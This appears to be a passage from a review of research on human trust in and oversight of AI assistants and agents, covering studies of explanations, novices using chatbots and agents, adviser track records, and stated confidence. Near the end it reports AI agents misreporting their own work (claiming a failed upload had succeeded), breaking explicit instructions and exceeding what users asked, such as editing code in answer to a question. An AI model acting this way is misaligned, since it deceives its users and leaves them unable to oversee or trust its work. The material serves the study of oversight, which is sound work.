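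*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning persuades people who can't check its answers. The participants were high school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, who saw answers to difficult science and mathematics questions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 57.3% of them correct. The figure rose to 64.5% when they also saw the model's reasoning and to 66.0% when they saw an argument in favour of the answer.

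Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but their figures support a weaker claim. The figures imply that people who saw only the answer accepted about 61% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, while people who also saw the reasoning accepted 76% and 55%. Nearly all of the increase was in right answers, and the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. The one-sided argument did slightly more harm, as people who saw it accepted about 58% of the wrong answers. People who saw arguments both for and against accepted about 47% of them. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points may be chance.

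Reasoning about an exam question may also be more useful to a reader than an agent's trace. The reasoning contains the solution, so someone who remembers some algebra can check a line of it. When a trace records a visit to a website, the reader can't check much unless they visit the site too.

These experiments leave out many of the people who most need to know whether an agent's work is right. Everyone in the coding study had some programming skill, and everyone in the web studies had used agents before. People who can't read code would presumably catch fewer silent faults than the six beginners did. It's harder to guess how people who have never used an agent would do with aquarium tickets, because a parent who often buys them might spot a wrong price that an engineer would miss.

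### Trusting a summary without checking it

Some users may not intend to check the system's work. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try CoSLR, a system of AI agents that helps users write systematic literature reviews, which are structured surveys of the research on a question. Most participants were students or researchers in software engineering, but they didn't need experience writing such reviews. CoSLR stops at set points and continues only when the user approves its work.

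After about 15 minutes with the system, participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Of the 63 participants, 22 chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 chose 1 or 2. High ratings were somewhat more common among non-researchers (10 of 23) than among researchers (12 of 40), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Islam and colleagues interpret the high ratings as willingness to accept AI summaries unchecked. The ratings show a stated intention at most, since the study didn't record whether anyone skipped a check. It also didn't measure the summaries' accuracy, so it can't show whether the trust was misplaced. The ratings may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI. People who gave higher ratings also tended to report that the system saved more time, although nobody had completed a review with it.

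The mandatory stops don't settle the matter, because a user can get past one with a single click. We also can't assume that the 19 more sceptical people would have caught the errors. In the coding experiment, participants made at least one extra check in 65 of 71 attempts but still left the silent fault in place in 43.

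## Trials of novices working with AI in an unfamiliar field

People who use AI for work outside their own field first have to state the problem, and they may not know which facts matter. Then they have to judge the answer and, if the AI only gives advice, carry out that advice themselves.

Most researchers who have studied novices gave them a chat assistant, so the results apply only partly to agents. An agent working on a computer carries out most of the task, but its user still has to write the request and decide whether to accept the result. The agent can sometimes make up for a vague request by opening the relevant files, but it won't learn from a file that a patient has a stiff neck. Judging the result may be harder with an agent, because the user gets a finished product instead of a series of replies.

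### Medical scenarios with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 adults in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they were happening at home. Each participant got one or two of ten scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Seven doctors had set the right answers. Bean and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three chatbots or told them to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The trial ran in 2024, so all three models are now old.

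Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which implies a rate a little under half.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition came up in conversation | Relevant condition in participant's answer |
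|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

A relevant condition came up in only about two thirds of conversations, probably because the model often had too little information. The larger loss came afterwards, as relevant conditions appeared in people's answers only about half as often as in the conversations.

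Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' answers averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants' judgment added very little. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's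 suggestions, which takes no medical training.

The gap of about 60 points between the models and their users probably overstates how much the users got wrong. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list matched, so longer lists had a better chance, and people's lists were short. If the models listed several conditions when tested alone, that accounts for some of the gap. The gap was much smaller for the decision about what to do. The models alone chose the best course in 56.3% of cases, so someone who followed their choice exactly would still have been wrong nearly half the time. People using the models chose the best course in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

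The chatbots could also be inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. To recognize that this advice was wrong, the second user would have needed to know already that the symptoms were dangerous.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the trouble real people had.

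Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer advice, but this may not leave people better off. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) covers 14,420 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. The share rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. A language model did the rating, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of a new model from other changes over time. The ratings also don't show whether people followed the advice.

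### Knowing which facts matter

Nearly everything in Bean's trial was new to the participants, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from a lack of medical knowledge. *LexPilot* (2026) includes a small experiment that isolates the first step, stating the problem. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law majors, read the claims and facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then described the case to a legal assistant from memory.

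The law majors included 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute, and the lay students included 68.1%. The two groups wrote descriptions of similar length, so the lay students seem to have written more about less important details. Memory may explain some of the difference, since a fact is easier to remember if you know why it matters. A person in a real dispute won't forget a written contract, but might not think to mention it.

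Some medical training seems to help people get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial of 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Most were about four years into their studies. They may have known what to tell the model, recognised the right diagnosis when they saw it, or both. The comparison with Bean's participants is loose because the cases and scoring differed.

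### Leading a chatbot and being led by it

Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, watched how novices divided the thinking between themselves and a chatbot. Eight students at a Canadian university used ChatGPT, running the small model 4o-mini, to repair a machine-learning script. They had taken an introductory course or taught themselves. The script was supposed to predict whether a person had a high income, and Bo and colleagues had planted three faults in it:

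- The model was complex enough to memorise its training examples.
- The script split the data into training and test sets without shuffling it first.
- High earners made up too small a share of the data, so the model learned to recognise them badly.

Participants led the model when they asked about an idea of their own. One who had worked out a possible cause asked, "What are the most important hyper parameters for Random Forest?" (A random forest is the type of machine-learning model in the script, and its hyperparameters are settings the programmer chooses.) Bo and colleagues describe participants as being led by the model when they asked an open question and followed its suggestions. One participant who didn't know how to start asked, "What is wrong with this code?"

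Overreliance was more common among people who let the model lead, probably because they lacked the knowledge to reject a bad suggestion. Underreliance was more common when people led. But letting the model lead could also produce underreliance. ChatGPT sometimes answered a broad question with more than ten possible fixes, and participants who couldn't sort through them in time passed over good ones. Leading could also produce overreliance, as when one participant asked for code to standardise the data, which a random forest doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without pointing this out.

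Bo and colleagues scored each repaired script on fresh data using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a script finds more of the high earners and wrongly flags fewer other people. The broken script scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. Participants' scripts scored between 0 and 0.28, so some participants had made the script worse.

Four of the five highest scorers had led in at least half of their exchanges. They may have scored well because they knew more, so this doesn't show that beginners should take charge. Scores correlated with results on a five-question knowledge quiz (0.93), but not with participants' ratings of their own experience. Bo and colleagues don't put much weight on this because the study had only eight participants.

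Many participants also had trouble telling whether a fix had worked. They could run the script as often as they liked, which gave them something close to ground-truth feedback, but they weren't sure which of the numbers it printed mattered, or whether to look at performance on the training data or the test data. If an agent had run the script for them, they would still have had to interpret the same numbers.

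The need to judge advice may explain why AI helps weaker workers in some trials and harms them in others. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews several of these trials. In one, new customer-support staff gained the most from an assistant trained on successful colleagues' conversations. In another, consultants who used AI on a task beyond the model's ability reached the right answer less often than consultants without it. The support staff received advice that was mostly worth following, while the consultants had to judge for themselves whether to follow the AI's advice.

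### Turning advice into finished work

Someone who gets good advice can still fail to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, about half of them worked with the internet alone, and the rest also had the leading language models of mid-2025. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five without (6.6%), a difference of one person.

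Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a reduction of about a quarter, no effect, or more than a doubling. They had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but too few did for the trial to reliably detect even a fairly large benefit.

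People with models did tend to get further. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So the advice seems to have helped people start and make progress more than it helped them finish, although the finding about steps comes from an analysis done after the trial.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that they may need more practice with the models. Novices who used the models more weren't more successful on the one task where the trial could test this. The trial can't separate these explanations from the possibility that the physical work was simply hard, and it doesn't show what novices could do with newer models.

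Novices gained more clearly when they only had to produce an answer on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Unlike Bean's participants, these novices often came close to or beat the scores of the models working alone. The tasks came from benchmarks, so someone who knew the subject had already written the questions, whereas Bean's participants had to write their own when describing symptoms to a chatbot.

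How far the work is from a person's own field matters too. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large UK company that compared web analysts who regularly write articles for the company's website, marketing specialists, and technical staff such as software developers (Fortune, 2026). With AI, the marketers nearly matched the regular writers at developing ideas for articles, according to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*. Expertise still mattered for the writing itself, and the technical staff, who were furthest from the field, gained little. A plausible reason is that writing an article takes many small judgments, and users may not know which version of a sentence is better when the AI offers one.

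### When an agent carries out the work

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave novices an agent that could do the whole job. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in agent mode with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 30 minutes for a task that job applicants once had several days to complete. Ma and colleagues classified eight participants as data science experts and 12 as novices, based on their self-rated experience. The novices were designers, product managers and software engineers.

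The data didn't record who had left, as the written brief pointed out, so somebody had to invent a stand-in. Without human guidance, the agent usually built the stand-in from the same information it then used to make predictions. For example, it might count everyone who works late and attends few meetings as having left, and then train a model to predict departures from late work and meetings. The model only has to reproduce the agent's own rule, so its accuracy is about 90% or higher even though it has learned nothing about who resigns. No error appears, and the high accuracy makes the failure look like an unusually good result.

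Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of them noticed it. The 11 included seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts, so expertise gave little protection. But the only two people who showed they understood the problem were data scientists.

Half of the novices ran all their code and produced example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But on questions about what they had built, novices averaged 22% and experts 51%. Only one of ten novices could say what information their model used, compared with four of seven experts. Two designers submitted complete work but scored zero. One had sent the agent only two messages, the first containing the entire brief and the second asking whether the result met the requirements.

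The employer's brief already stated the problem, so the novice could paste it in and have the agent do the work. The novice still had to judge the result, and the agent's review of its own work was a poor substitute for that judgment. Another participant had agents critique each other and also missed the flaw. Even the language model that helped the researchers grade the work sometimes overlooked it, and they had to correct its scores.

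Paying attention wasn't enough either. One designer read through the agent's output but said she could not "really pick out issues". Another spent the session asking the agent about concepts, built almost nothing and couldn't recall the details afterwards. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis. Most caught the errors that the text stated openly, but nobody caught an error that required comparing a sentence with a number. The sentence described a correlation of almost exactly zero as if it were a real negative one.

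People who stayed more involved understood their work better but finished less of it. The short time limit worsened this trade-off. People who already knew more may also have found it easier to stay involved. Ma and colleagues present their findings as ideas for larger studies to test.

A randomized trial supports the link between using an agent and understanding less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some had an agent running on GPT-4.1 that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot on the same model that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. An ordinary chatbot would have helped them more. The participants had coded for an average of five years, so they were novices only in a loose sense.

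The students with the agent finished faster and produced better games, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from a better game. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting game, the agent group did worse. The adjustment is debatable, since a student who built an equally good game without an agent was probably more capable or more determined in ways that a short quiz on web programming wouldn't measure.

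Scores on that quiz, which everyone took at the start, predicted how well students in both groups understood their code, but predicted the quality of the first game only among students who had written most of it themselves. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted games about as good as everyone else's, so an employer or teacher who saw only the game could not have told which students understood their code.

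## Experiments on how trust follows an AI's record

Someone who can't judge an AI's work can still judge the AI by its record, and accept a new answer because earlier ones were right. This is sensible if the person knows how the earlier answers turned out and the new task resembles the earlier ones. Researchers have studied what people do when one of these conditions fails, mostly using chatbots or simulated advisers instead of agents because participants can get through many short answers in one session.

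### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects its power to persuade. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one, they judged whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They got about half the questions right.

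Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser argued for the answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to the adviser's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and others got no such feedback.

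The first three experiments used undergraduates and GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since retired. The table gives the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Participant's own answer | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
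| 3 (106 people) | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the unhelpful assistant persuaded more people than the helpful one when there was no feedback, but that gap could easily be chance. This experiment is the best evidence that feedback made the record matter, because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments ran at different times.

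With feedback, people clearly learned from the adviser's record. But in the third experiment, the adviser's last piece of advice was always false, and participants had started out right and, on average, 95% confident. So the 67% who followed an adviser with a perfect record gave up a correct answer. Feedback on the first four questions had accurately shown them that the adviser had been reliable so far, which made them easier to mislead on the fifth.

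People with an unhelpful adviser learned less from its record than they could have. In the first experiment, 61% still agreed with it just after watching it get four out of four questions wrong. Part of this was guesswork, since they had little confidence in their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance. But judging by the record, they were more likely to be right if they did the opposite of what the adviser said.

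### Noticing an error without doubting the adviser

The people who got no feedback did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, the unhelpful one persuaded them 53% of the time and the helpful one 83%. Afterwards, they also rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one. They resisted some of the false claims but trusted the next one as much as ever. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable until someone else confirmed it.

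The resistance also depended on how confident people were in their own answers. In the pooled results for the AI advisers, a true claim was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one if the person had been 90% sure of the opposite answer, but only about one point more persuasive if they had been 50% sure. People who consult an AI about an unfamiliar field are usually closer to 50% sure. Confidence isn't much protection either, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly were no harder to persuade, though those who liked effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

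Even the people who knew that their assistant kept getting things wrong couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, participants with the unhelpful assistant rated the possibility that it was mistaken (5.7 out of 7) about the same as the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9), which the researchers had done. The two explanations call for different responses, since a mistaken assistant might improve if you give it better information.

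### Whether trust grows, and the comparison with human advisers

The fourth experiment used GPT-5 and adults recruited online in the United States. Everyone got feedback, and some participants got advice from another participant instead of the AI. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversations, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. By the fifth, the helpful AI persuaded 90% and the mixed one 55%.

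The fall is clear, but the evidence that good advice adds nothing is weaker. The 83% baseline leaves little room for an increase. It is also slightly high, because most of the advice in the first conversations was true, compared with half in the last. If the baseline includes only the first conversations with the mixed AI, where half of the advice was false, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. This analysis was exploratory, and the increase was no longer statistically significant with a broader baseline. A clean record probably adds some trust, though most of the trust was there before the AI had any record.

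Over all the conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. A good record helped the AI but not the humans, who persuaded 51% of people in the last conversation after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. These results do not show a general preference for AI over people. The researchers referred to both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor". Almost everyone who had the AI guessed that it was an AI, but so did 53% of those who had a human, and this belief made no detectable difference to whether they switched.

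The gap more likely reflects differences in the arguments. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. The human advisers were ordinary participants, less persuasive than a physics teacher would have been, and they had to argue for an assigned answer, about half the time against their own first choice. Even when that answer was true, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI.

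### Learning what an AI's stated confidence means

An AI can state how confident it is in each answer so that users can check the doubtful ones, but its stated confidence may be systematically too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Each of their 200 online participants watched 50 one-second animations of moving coloured dots. After each animation, an AI said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and the participant judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. Participants found out immediately whether they had judged correctly.

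The AI was right half the time, and the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. In the overconfident version, the AI typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and about 50% when it was wrong, so participants had to learn that a stated 60% usually meant the AI was wrong.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
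|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People coped about equally well with an overconfident AI and an underconfident one, but had much more trouble when the AI's confidence was reversed. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants still judged no more than 60% of the later trials correctly, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. These participants seem to have stopped using the AI's confidence without learning to interpret it in reverse.

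Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a short equation. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance that the person gives it of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

where b stands for the person's general trust in the AI and w for the weight they give to its stated confidence. After each answer, the person compares v with the result, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust b by a fraction of the difference. They adjust w too, by an amount that also depends on how far the stated confidence was from 50%.

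The average participant began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. If the AI said it was 90% sure, this person would have estimated its chance of being right at about 89%. If the AI was then wrong and the person adjusted by a tenth of the difference, their estimate the next time it said 90% would be about 83%. But if it said 10%, their estimate would be 36%, up from 29%. A single confident error therefore makes the person give less weight to the AI's stated confidence, whether high or low. The equation predicted about three quarters of participants' judgments.

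The conditions were ideal for learning because feedback came within seconds and the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have scored 97%. On general-assistant tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence scores had improved little at picking out failures, and users can't make up for that by relearning what a score means. Most people would also need weeks or months to collect fifty agent runs with verified results.

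### Explanations and pauses matched to the user's trust

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) changed how an AI presented its advice depending on how much the user trusted it at that moment, without changing its accuracy. The participants were university graduates answering school science questions (30 per group) and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms (20 per group). Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

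Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how they responded to its diagnoses. Doctors who disagreed with the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. The study did not assign trust levels at random, so some of the difference may come from which doctors tend to distrust an AI, but it did test the changes to the presentation in a proper experiment.

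When a participant's trust fell below 5, one version of the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. At those times, the explanations reduced rejection of right answers by 13–31% and improved final accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task. When trust rose above 8, another version gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also helped when trust was high, but showing distrustful users a ten-second notice that the AI was thinking did not help.

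The supporting explanations probably helped people tell good advice from bad. They helped most with an overconfident version of the AI, which averaged 64% on the science questions, while participants working alone averaged 67%. Each question had only two options, so exactly one side of every disagreement was right, and the similar averages meant that neither side had much of an advantage. Simply agreeing with the AI more often therefore wouldn't have raised accuracy much. The explanations may have helped because GPT-4o, which wrote them, could make a better case for a true statement about school science than for a false one. An AI working on questions beyond its ability may not argue better for true statements than for false ones.

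Explanations that appeared every time worked less well, and for the doctors, constant supporting explanations reduced accuracy. Timing explanations well therefore requires measuring the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason report similar benefits with a real language model as the assistant, but their predictions of trust from people's behaviour alone were too inaccurate to use. In the experiments, users were asked about their trust after every problem, which few people would tolerate for long.

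### Telling people what the AI can't do

Developers often respond to misplaced trust by warning users about a system's limitations. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning on 418 members of the British public. Each judged 15 predictions by an AI that examines photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. With each photograph, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

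The researchers gave five groups of participants different introductions. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

People who got the warning rated their trust about 6 points out of 100 higher than the group that saw no examples. Ventura and colleagues interpret this difference as partial support for disclosing limitations. But the warned group had also seen examples, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw the same mixture of examples without the warning. Trust did not differ significantly between those two groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the warning itself had any effect.

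People's trust also did not come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases, although the statistical models meant to test this directly did not produce reliable estimates. People had little to learn from, because nobody told them which lesions were malignant. The cases they happened to see affected their ratings more than the introduction did. Knowing that blurring can disrupt an AI's predictions doesn't help someone decide whether to believe a particular prediction about an ordinary photograph.

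### Why success on a hard task misleads

Users learn from feedback how the AI did on past tasks, but they still have to guess how it will do on the next one. They usually guess as they would about another person. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can surely do single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first, but an AI's abilities don't have to follow that order.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, illustrate how a more capable model can serve a person worse. In their example, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each kind. After trying both models, she gives A only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. She sees B answer the hardest questions, so she gives it all 300, and it gets 200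 right and 100 wrong.

B has answered twice as many questions correctly, so she is better off with B if she can ignore the wrong answers, but A is the better choice if each wrong answer hurts her more than a right one helps. B can do everything A can do, and the harm comes entirely from her reasonable guess about what else B can do.

To study how people judge what a language model can do, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 guesses from online participants, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimates. When they did revise them, the changes were regular enough for software to predict.

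The researchers then used these predictions to estimate which questions people would hand over to various models. When the stakes were high, the largest models, including GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people drew overconfident conclusions about them from short interactions. The models and their ranking are now out of date, and the researchers only simulated people's choices. But the mismatch can arise with any system whose abilities are uneven in ways people don't expect. At OpenAI, for instance, agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

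*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### What 20 clean runs show

A user whose agent has completed 20 runs without a mistake may feel that she knows it well. But if the agent fails in a share f of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − f)^20. This chance drops to 5% when f is about 13.9%:

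1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 clean runs are still compatible with an agent that fails about one time in seven. She would need 59 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 299 to rule out one above 1%. The four right answers that persuaded so many of Jones's participants are compatible with an adviser that is wrong 53% of the time.

The calculation applies only to tasks like those already seen. If all 20 runs were new hotel bookings, they give no evidence about whether the agent can cancel one, and it might fail at that every time. The calculation also assumes that the user would have noticed a failure. In the coding experiment with hidden faults, people fixed about 40% of the faults. If a user catches 40% of an agent's failures, 20 runs in which she notices none are compatible with a true failure rate of about 35%.

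### Too little trust after an error

People can also give up on an AI too soon. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A user who drops agents at the first error will often drop a good one, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in its first five jobs.

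Errors on simple tasks seem to reduce trust the most. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system to be less accurate if it failed at something they considered easy. This is the calculus mistake in reverse. If an agent's abilities don't follow the human order of difficulty, a silly error in an address is weak evidence of whether it can reconcile a set of accounts.

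The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests why one error can put people off an algorithm, while many people still followed a chatbot after four errors in a row. Some participants got only a one-line hint from the AI, with no argument for its answer. After four wrong hints with feedback, 6% followed the fifth, compared with 21% of those who had a conversation. The forecasting algorithms also gave answers without arguing for them. An AI that argues for each answer may be able to keep persuading people who have good reason to distrust it.

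Trust also depends on which failures people see. Suppose one agent fails at 5 jobs in 100 and reports every failure, while another fails at 15 but the user notices only 3. The second agent will look better, although it fails three times as often. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but a developer who follows this advice may lose customers to one who doesn't.

### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

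Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with the AI. To judge whether that agreement was appropriate, researchers also need to know the right answer, which is unknown for many real decisions.

Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail, with fog on both paths and a storm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is correct about the distance. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. An experimenter who defined the right answer as the shorter path would record this as appropriate reliance. But the hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone with more experience, and a study that offers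 only "accept" or "reject" can't capture these choices.

The objection to measuring agreement applies to some of these experiments more than others. Jones and colleagues mainly measure how often people took the AI's side, and readers can tell only from the design whether people were right to do so. Srinivasan and Thomason count the acceptance of wrong answers and the rejection of right ones separately, which largely answers the objection. The lack of a known right answer is harder to fix. Even the cost of an aquarium visit depended on which day's price one thought the family should use.

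Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust is a useful goal for well-defined problems, where the options and relevant facts are known. They argue that a more rigorous definition of good reliance, based on comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, would require knowing the value of every outcome in advance, so it would work only when most of the problem has already been solved. Many agent errands, such as booking a room for two adults, are defined well enough for calibrated trust to be a useful goal. Planning a family's move to another city isn't, and an agent may change what the family wants by showing them districts they hadn't considered.

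The narrow choice of responses may matter more for someone supervising an agent. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. The experiment needed that rule, but people have good reason to look something up when an adviser has been wrong four times in a row.

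## Session logs, surveys and incidents from everyday use

People using AI for their own work can look things up, ask a colleague or give up halfway, all of which experiments tend to rule out. Records of everyday use capture some of this, but nobody planted the faults, so researchers have no list of known errors to check the records against. A session log shows what the user typed and what the agent did, but it reveals an error only if someone reacted to it. Usage statistics count approvals and interruptions without showing whether the agent was right. Surveys record what people say they do, and incident reports describe single failures that somebody thought worth reporting. All of these sources miss errors that no user noticed. Researchers who build software with agents themselves can find some of these errors, but they are then studying their own use.

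### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The users had put their logs in public repositories or agreed to share them. Most of these users were presumably programmers, and the study doesn't separate them by skill.

The researchers searched the logs for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown visible in the log because the user corrected the agent or objected to what it did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed such episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a sample the researchers read, the model had sometimes flagged behaviour that the user hadn't minded, or blamed the agent for something the log couldn't show. A second pass discarded nearly half of the episodes, leaving 16,118. Two experts judged 93%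 of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that a failed upload had succeeded |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that had worked |
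| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.2% | Treated a question as permission to edit code |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | Used an incorrect file path |

(An episode can belong to more than one category.)

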